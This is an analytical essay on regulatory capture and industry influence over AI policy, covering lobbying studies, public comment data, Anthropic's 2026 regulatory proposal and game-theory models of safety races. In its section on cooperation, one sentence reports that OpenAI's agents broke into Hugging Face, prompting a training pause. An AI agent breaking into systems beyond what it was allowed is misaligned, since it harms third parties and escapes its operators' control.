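The best-known account of how industries influence policy comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Companies can prevail in a democracy, even though consumers far outnumber them, because each consumer has little at stake. One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 a person. The oil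 companies gained enough from the quota to justify a long campaign for it, but few voters would study oil policy to save $25, and fewer still would change their vote over it when the same representative also decided on taxes and war.

The number of companies also matters. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to an industry, and a campaign for it would cost $10 million. A company with 40 per cent of the market would gain $40 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if its rivals gave nothing. In an industry of 100 equal companies, each would gain only $1 million, so they would have to share the cost, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. The public would find it even harder to fund a campaign against the law. If the law cost 100 million people $2 each, their total loss would be twice the industry's gain, but each would have only $2 at stake.

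Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021) explains. It suggests that a few large sellers should lobby more effectively than many small ones, although Stigler called this only a plausible conjecture. Organised customers can also oppose them. Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets, whose main customers were farmers. The banks and other large companies that buy frontier AI could similarly resist a law that raised their costs. People who are affected by AI but don't buy it, such as a bank's clerks or borrowers, would find it harder to organise.

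Industries often prefer protection from newcomers to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck damages a road equally in either case. But private and public motives can produce the same rule. Across all the states, limits on four-wheeled trucks were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislators only wanted to prevent damage.

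Industries also gain influence because regulators need information. An agency that has to decide whether an AI model is dangerous needs access to the model, people who can test it and some knowledge of how the developer trained it. The developer has all of these and usually pays its staff more than the agency can. If the agency gets most of its information from the developer, the agency's staff may come to see the problem as the developer does. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things".

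### When influence amounts to capture

Scholars have long quoted Olney's letter as proof that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one lawyer expected to happen. They think people are far too quick to claim capture, often on the evidence that a rule benefits the industry it covers.

Carpenter and Moss's own definition of capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, is stricter. Regulation is captured only if it consistently departs from the public interest and favours the industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". One of their examples is a set of American rules on cotton dust in factories. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rules as a barrier to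 newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules might have lasted because the public liked them, or because almost any American law is hard to change.

A rule can also be worth having even if it burdens small firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug regulation. Large companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, but most people would still want the proof. Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, in which regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, in which it does less good than it could. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer.

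Any such judgement needs a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims that legislators wrote into the law. This works well for an old agency with a clear mandate, but less well for AI in the United States, where much of the argument is about what the law should aim to do.

### Two studies of AI companies

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the AI industry's influence on policy in the United States. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were with experts in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered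 most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These numbers reflect what experts noticed, which may differ from what changed the law. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have reminded experts of channels they would not have named on their own. The low figure for donations probably also reflects when the experts were asked. One who did not yet consider donations important expected that to change.

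Most of the experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that it might obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought developers had little reason to try, because they were not yet making money from their products. That reason no longer holds, since businesses now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Another thought that billion-dollar training runs kept newcomers out more effectively than any regulation could, which is still a good argument at the frontier.

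In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for influence by AI companies in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, pressure on other companies, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two readers marked the mechanisms they saw in each article, then discussed their differences and agreed on 249 instances. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

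Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their results show why the count cannot do that. Before their discussion, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3 per cent of the 75 sampled from Reuters, and neither set would include private meetings that no journalist heard about.

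The list is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. Apart from public debate, the largest category was evasion of existing law, including copyright and privacy law. A company that breaks copyright law may owe damages, but this is capture only if the company also changes how the government writes or applies that law. The study is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of how often capture happens.

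### How companies gain influence

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised specific safeguards once tests showed that a model had reached a given level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. California later required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so its law built on documents that the leading companies already had. That may be a sensible place to start, but it can leave less attention for other subjects. Another expert complained that the focus on generated text and images had drawn attention away from police and military use of AI.

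According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. Much of the lobbying takes place at meetings and dinners, and trade associations do a good deal of it. An association can make a position chosen by a few large members look like an industry consensus. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

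Campaign money can have an effect before anyone spends it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm later helped set up a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also backed it, and Birhane and colleagues report pledges of tens of millions of dollars. Heavy spending can still fail, as it did in a New York congressional primary in 2026.

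Companies can also supply the wording of a law. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google asked it to make clear that the act did not cover open-source software. The final text exempts open-source systems, except for certain uses such as high-risk ones, though legislators may have wanted this exemption anyway. In California, a coalition called the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, proposed exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill. Early suggestions probably matter most, because later arguments tend to be about changes to an existing text.

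A company can give academics who already agree with it grants, a professorship or a seat on an advisory board, so that their views travel further. Research funding rarely works by paying people to change their minds. University researchers also need computing power that only the companies can provide, which makes some questions easier to study than others. One expert recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, and a large share had. Foundations can favour research in the same way, and Birhane's laboratory depends on grants from several of them.

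Staff carry knowledge and contacts between jobs. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had criticized technology companies, joined the French developer Mistral as an adviser and shareholder. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the AI Act. Companies also pay for some technical staff in Congress. These staff may prevent badly designed laws, but a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise also made the strictest proposals less likely. A government that hired no one from the industry would avoid this problem but would know much less about AI.

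AI companies' control of technical information strengthens all their other channels of influence. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and developers have said little about the data they train on. Until Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, outsiders generally overestimated how much computing its models took to train. A legislator who had relied on those estimates to decide which models a law should cover could have missed the ones it was meant for.

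### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of self-interest

In June 2026, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set off a sharp dispute about the company's motives. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation of frontier models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. An independent evaluator would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

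Amodei had been wary of detailed rules. The essay explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei thinks the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public, have since settled the question. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to support it. It also prepared a bill, which Politico published in October.

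Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues against Amodei in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Miller says that only rich companies could afford the tests and staff needed to comply, and that restrictions on open-source models would push their users towards companies such as Anthropic. Miller compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs write the approval rules for generic ones.

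On open models, Miller relies partly on Senate testimony in which Amodei said they were "going down a very dangerous path". The June essay does not mention open models, but the proposed rules could still affect them more than closed ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A careful regulator would so have reason to demand more proof of safety before an open release. That would help Anthropic commercially and would also be a reasonable response to a real difference in risk.

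The cost of compliance depends on the threshold. If testing cost $5 million, it would add 0.05 per cent to the cost of a model that took $10 billion to develop, but 50 per cent to one that took $10 million. A threshold could exempt the cheaper model, but Amodei gives no figure, and choosing one is difficult. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, while a much lower one would cover more of Anthropic's smaller rivals.

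In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) adds that any fixed threshold covers more firms as the technology spreads, including some that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models, which would make it easier to exempt small firms and would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

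In Anthropic's defence, the rules would apply to its own models, which are among the most capable and therefore among the most likely to fail a test. Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism and warns that AI companies could become powerful enough to capture the state. But he would allow private organisations to do the testing under government supervision. Wei and colleagues' experts worried about such evaluators, who may depend on developers for business and move in the same circles. Their independence would depend largely on who chose and paid them.

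Anthropic could sincerely believe in these rules and still profit from them. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that Anthropic had brought about rules that served the public worse than some realistic alternative. Miller gives good reasons to examine the proposal closely, but does not show that Anthropic has done this.

### Does the industry speak with one voice?

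AI companies disagree in public about some of the most important questions in AI policy. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require disclosure from large developers. Much of the industry, including OpenAI, had fought California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mixed feelings about it. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, companies opposed the bill "with all their might", although it covered only the largest developers and a narrow class of models.

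AI companies are also divided over open models. Meta and IBM have campaigned for exemptions for these models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned senators about their dangers. A July 2026 open letter on open-source AI split the industry again, and rival super PACs now compete in elections. The companies' positions often match their business interests. Meta has released its Llama models for others to download, whereas Anthropic sells access to closed models.

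Such divisions help legislators, because each company has a reason to expose weak arguments from the others and the technical knowledge to do it. A small developer can also benefit when a large one wants the same exemption. But companies that disagree about a bill may still share assumptions. OpenAI in 2023 and Amodei in 2024 both called the testing of AI models "nascent" and argued on that basis for developing the tests further before writing detailed rules. People who wanted immediate limits on how companies use AI would have found little support from either.

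### Rules that protect incumbents, and safety talk that avoids rules

Critics make two opposite charges against the leading developers. One is that they exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain strict rules that small rivals cannot meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. Baptists had moral reasons to support bans on alcohol sales, and bootleggers supported the bans because they profited from illegal sales. In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists, and their sincerity gives respectable cover to companies that want protection from competition.

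The other charge is that developers use safety work to avoid strict rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that tests and voluntary commitments can persuade officials that the industry is already dealing with the problem. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire from crossing it. When a company writes its own safety policy, chooses the tests and reports the results, legislators may feel they have little to add. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety work is useless, and a test can find real dangers while also helping the company delay a law.

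The record up to 2024 fits Yew and Judge better. If strict rules mainly protected large companies, those companies should have welcomed SB 1047, and most of Wei and colleagues' experts would have been less worried about weak regulation. Amodei's 2026 proposals are harder to explain as avoidance, because they would let the government stop Anthropic from selling a product. But they cover four dangers and leave out many other concerns, including copyright, privacy and discrimination. A binding law on those four could still make it easier for the industry to argue that it needs no more regulation.

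Both charges can be true of the same rule. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a rule costs them almost nothing and doesn't make their products safer, but competitors have to spend money to catch up. One way to judge a proposal is therefore by what it would make the leading developers change. Requiring companies to publish a safety policy would change little for one that already has one. Giving the government power to block releases could cost Anthropic far more than the tests would, if the government were willing to use that power.

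## Whose views reach policymakers

Lobbying by AI companies would matter less if officials heard just as much from everyone else. Researchers have counted who testifies at hearings, who answers government consultations and whom journalists quote. They have also examined the evidence these people cite and the policies they favour. It is much harder to measure whether these contributions change any decisions.

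To measure companies' influence on a rule, a researcher would have to know what the agency would have done without them. Suppose an agency proposes a rule on AI testing. Of the 100 comments it receives, 80 come from companies that want a weaker rule, and the final rule is weaker. The companies may have persuaded the agency, or its officials may have changed their minds after reading the other 20 comments or followed orders from a new president.

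An official's mention of a comment is also weak evidence that the comment had influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules. When an agency cited a public comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, to protect their rules in court. Other researchers, including Susan Webb Yackee, have found that comments do change rules and that businesses have more influence than other commenters. These findings concern regulation in general. Many of the US government's requests for comment on AI have not led to a rule, so there is no outcome to compare with the comments.

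### Who takes part

Few people answer public consultations, although anyone can. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of them. The US government received 326 comments on open-weight models in 2024, about one for every million Americans. Australia received 510 on a 2023 paper about responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on its plan for ethical AI. None of the three governments advertised widely. Individuals wrote 74 per cent of the American comments but only 36 per cent of those that Australia published. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the comments, and civil society organisations sent three.

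Legislators choose who speaks at hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. The paper's text counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them worked only for technology companies, three combined research with a role in the industry, and two had left the industry. Industry's share is therefore 38 per cent if only the first group counts, 52 per cent with the second added, and 62 per cent with all three. The highest figure groups William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei ran frontier developers, and no witness spoke for a trade union or a consumer group.

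The Senate also held nine forums on AI in late 2023, with 165 guests according to Fortune (2023). The first drew the most criticism. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* reports that 13 of its 22 attendees were technology chief executives. Deborah Raji, a researcher who attended, suspected that officials wrongly assumed civil society groups knew less about the technology. But the first forum was not typical. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects. They spoke alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz.

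In September 2024 the White House discussed AI infrastructure with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, and no academics or civil society groups attended. The subject partly explains the guest list, since these companies build or use data centres, but people who live near data centres also have a stake in where they are built.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises research on AI risks for governments, had a broader set of reviewers, with 30 organisations that it classes as civil society and 18 from industry. One of the 30, Nasscom, is the trade association of India's technology industry, so the labels need checking even here.

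The shares below are only roughly comparable, because each source defines industry in its own way.

| Who took part | Share from industry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commenters on open-weight models, United States | 12% | Aaronson and Moreno |
| Commenters on ethical AI, Colombia | 25% | Aaronson and Moreno |
| Commenters on responsible AI, Australia | 30% | Aaronson and Moreno |
| Organisations reviewing the safety report | 38% | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
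| Witnesses at six Senate hearings | 38–62% | Leach |
| Attendees at the first Senate forum | 59% | Oxford Political Review |

Industry's share of participants is highest where participation is by invitation and lowest where anyone can write in. Invited guests also get more attention than people who write in. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, while committee staffs are about 40 per cent smaller than they once were. Lobbyists can follow up in person, and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 who worked on AI in 2025.

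### The evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of what participants contribute. They wanted to test the idea of information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match.

The researchers searched for dockets, the public files in which US agencies collect comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that closely concerned AI and had led to some government response. These held 13,698 comments. They removed 10,452 comments under two pages long, then duplicates, unreadable files and extra attachments, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the citations. In a test sample, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations that people had marked by hand, depending on the form of the citation.

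Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare commenters at equal length. In simplified form, it is

log(expected citations) = a + b + 1.26 × log(length) + organisation + docket

Here a sets the level for a business comment of typical length, b is how much another type of commenter differs from a business, and length is relative to the typical comment. The last two terms account for organisations that always cite heavily and for dockets whose questions call for more evidence. For civil society groups, b is 0.842. Because the model uses a logarithmic scale, their expected number of citations is e^0.842, or 2.32, times the business figure.

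| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The differences among the first four groups are not statistically significant, but all four cite clearly more than businesses do. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally while their trade associations provide the legal sources. If so, the low figure for businesses understates how much cited material industry as a whole gives regulators.

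The researchers found no reliable difference between companies and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. They had also expected companies to do so more, as food companies had in an earlier public health study. Self-citation was common, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of it. Thirteen of those were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Businesses differed mainly in citing more of their own preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. Preprints made up about 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

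Tran and colleagues conclude from this that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This conclusion covers only comments, and companies can also reach policymakers through lobbying, testimony and the press.

Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer may cite nothing and still give the agency information that nobody else has, such as the results of unpublished tests of its own model. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations, which a company can supply without citing anything. The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to officials, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But the study did not record which policies the commenters wanted, and a group can cite many kinds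 of source in support of a single policy.

The study also excluded short comments, at least 8,327 of which came from individuals. Those made up 61 per cent of everything the agencies received, so the study provides little information about the people who sent most of the comments. The paper reproduces two near-identical letters from a mass campaign, one by an artist and the other by the owner of a small animation business. Both writers accuse AI companies of taking their work without consent and object to special exceptions from copyright law. Leaving out such letters makes sense in a study of citations, and earlier research suggests that mass campaigns rarely change rules, though this study did not measure whether any comment influenced an agency.

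### Whom journalists quote

Officials also learn about AI from the news, and Birhane and colleagues cite two studies to show that companies dominate the coverage. In one, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hanna Barakat examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and reported that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society supplied 6 per cent of quotes, according to Birhane and colleagues. The newspaper also tended to treat insiders as experts and outsiders as sceptics. The study covered one newspaper over three months. Its sample included company news, such as a lawsuit by Elon Musk's X, and reporters can hardly cover such stories without quoting the company.

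The other is a 2023 study by the organisation Rootcause, which examined 1,000 articles and found no civil society voice among the 25 people or organisations that journalists quoted most. Such a list favours large organisations, because a hundred charities quoted once each would be missing from it even if together they had more quotes than OpenAI. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate*, the fund supported the research. The fund also supports civil society groups that work on AI, and Birhane's laboratory, so it has an interest in the result.

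Comparing academics with one another is more informative because it holds the profession constant. According to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, 16 per cent of the AI scholars in its British and American sample had ties to industry, and they received 64.8 per cent of the news mentions, nearly ten times as many per person as the other scholars. They received 18.3 per cent of academic citations, only about 1.2 times as many per person, so scholarly standing doesn't explain the gap in news mentions.

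Media attention is also uneven among companies. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* attributes 22 per cent of company-level AI coverage in 2025 to OpenAI and 4 per cent to Anthropic, based on 12,000 articles from 37 markets. But coverage does not necessarily give a company a chance to speak, and it may be hostile. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, including the *New York Times*, which found their reporting on AI from 2020 to 2023 more critical than scholars had assumed.

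### Signs of influence

Leach looks for influence in what senators said at the six hearings. They often repeated three ideas that company witnesses favoured: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies should lead. In one case, the order of events is consistent with influence. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

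The paper also pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally, that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the idea from Dally's testimony. The phrase was common, and both men could have picked it up from the press.

The second hearing shows more clearly that people can testify without prevailing. Two of its three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal told the hearing that he did not think a pause would happen, so a count of witnesses alone would have overstated the proposal's prospects.

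Consultations offer few clues of this kind. Aaronson and Moreno found little evidence that officials in the three countries had responded to the comments they received. Even if officials had responded, it could be hard to tell whose views had influenced them. Anonymous commenters in the American consultation strongly favoured open-source AI, but Meta and IBM favour it too, so a decision to leave open models alone could have reflected the views of either group.

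The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Academics and civil society groups took part in drafting it, but the developers also had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Birhane and colleagues write that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. They rely on a commentary by three critics of the code, which is evidence that the text changed but not of who was responsible. A stronger test would compare each draft with the requests that companies and other participants had made just before it. If the drafters had repeatedly adopted wording that only the developers wanted, there would be much better evidence that the developers influenced the code.

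### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that many people want more regulation than they are getting. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Britain's Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, in which 72 per cent of respondents wanted stronger regulation in order to feel comfortable with AI. The British government has delayed its AI bill. In another 2025 study, 68 per cent of 2,000 responses raised risks to privacy and civil rights. That year, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at stopping American states from regulating AI.

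Companies fall on both sides of this gap. Hundreds of chief executives signed an open letter that said Europe must choose between innovation and regulation, while Amodei's 2026 proposals would let the US government block a dangerous model. But those proposals leave out privacy, so people who worry mainly about privacy would get a strict law that doesn't address their concern.

The surveys are a poor guide to public support for any particular law, because "stronger regulation" could mean licences for frontier models or limits on facial recognition. Answers also depend on the question. In a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, cited by Aaronson and Moreno, respondents preferred AI companies to do the regulating, yet only 21 per cent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. A government that goes against the polls may be serving the industry, but it may instead think that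 respondents gave too little weight to economic growth or competition with China.

### Few speakers, many positions?

Policymakers have sometimes heard different positions even from a narrow set of speakers. At the first Senate hearing in 2023, Altman called for stricter government oversight of AI, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

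Speakers from outside industry do not always oppose it, either. In September 2025 a House subcommittee debated preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. This would spare developers from following different rules in each state. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists three witnesses who argued for preemption: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and David Bray of the Stimson Center, both think tanks, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. Counting these witnesses by employer would show two think tanks and a university, but not that all three took the same side.

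California's SB 1047 divided almost every interested group. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while fellow AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Elon Musk and Hollywood actors were also in favour, and Meta, Google and Nancy Pelosi were against. The paper wrongly lists OpenAI as a supporter too. Legislators had heard more than one view, so one-sided input does not explain why the bill failed.

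Views varied less on whether to build these systems at all. Leach found that most participants in the Senate hearings took the benefits of AI for granted and gave much less attention to its energy use, its environmental harm or who would receive the gains. Leach considers many of the promised benefits speculative. A reader who finds them credible could see this agreement as sound judgement, but would still want someone to ask about the harms.

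Policymakers have heard from more critics of the industry since then. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute (2026), told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 about the risks that AI companies pose to the economy. The Senate HELP Committee's *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026) lists the head of an Indianapolis employment agency and a labour researcher from George Mason University among the witnesses at a July hearing.

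Different groups may reach different officials. In one week of March 2026, technology companies including OpenAI and Google funded an event in Washington to promote AI, and the union federation AFL-CIO sponsored another on how to protect workers from it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reports that members of Congress went to both, but mentions Trump administration officials only at the companies' event.

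## Why coordination on safety may be worth having

More competition, the usual remedy for a market with too few sellers, may also give frontier AI developers a reason to spend less on safety.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They describe AI safety as a possible collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social effects, and it can still compete on everything else.

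The paper uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are invented, with company A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or cut corners on safety. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 if both had been careful. This is a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead.

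If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful pays when

3p + 0 × (1 − p) > 4p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is never true. But suppose B could quickly find out that A was cutting corners and respond, so that A's gain from doing it alone fell from 4 to 2. Being careful would then pay whenever p was above one half, and A's trust in B would start to matter. A law that cost a company 2 whenever it cut corners would work better still. It would reduce the original payoffs of 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, and being careful would pay even if A did not trust B at all.

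Companies don't always deserve help cooperating. Sellers in a price war face similar payoffs, and their customers benefit when they fail to cooperate. Askell and colleagues point out that competition law exists partly to prevent such cooperation. Safety is different if the companies' failure to cooperate also harms the public.

The argument assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues accept that this may be wrong, since late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. Many businesses already pay two AI suppliers and can switch between them, so a lead may not last. But easy switching also means a developer that slows down can lose customers quickly.

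People inside the companies say the pressure is real. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). That argument also suits companies that don't want to slow down. OpenAI paused training on its own that month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a company can pause alone, at least briefly.

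### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how the closeness of a race can affect safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

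A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The best the rival can get by overtaking is therefore just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival can expect s(1 − e). The rival will overtake if

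s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, it can raise safety to 0.5 and still stay ahead. At a safety level of 0.6 it would be overtaken, because the rival's payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from staying behind.

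The leading team can take more precautions when its lead is larger. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the level of safety the team can maintain rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when e = 1, and from 0.5 to 1 when e = 0.4. A team with no rivals would take every precaution. This result is uncomfortable for anyone worried about concentration, because the dominant developer that buyers have most reason to fear is also the safest in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

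However, safety in the model depends on the size of the lead, Δ, which is different from market concentration. Two companies with equally good models could split the whole market between them. Buyers would have little choice, but Δ would be zero and neither company could take any safety precautions without falling behind. Frontier AI may be closer to this than to a secure monopoly, since Anthropic and OpenAI dominate business spending but neither has a large technical lead.

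Reducing e makes the race safer without making any developer dominant. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise of this kind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A company that meant this would have an e close to zero towards that project. But the charter doesn't define which projects qualify, and keeping the promise would reduce the number of leading projects from two to one.

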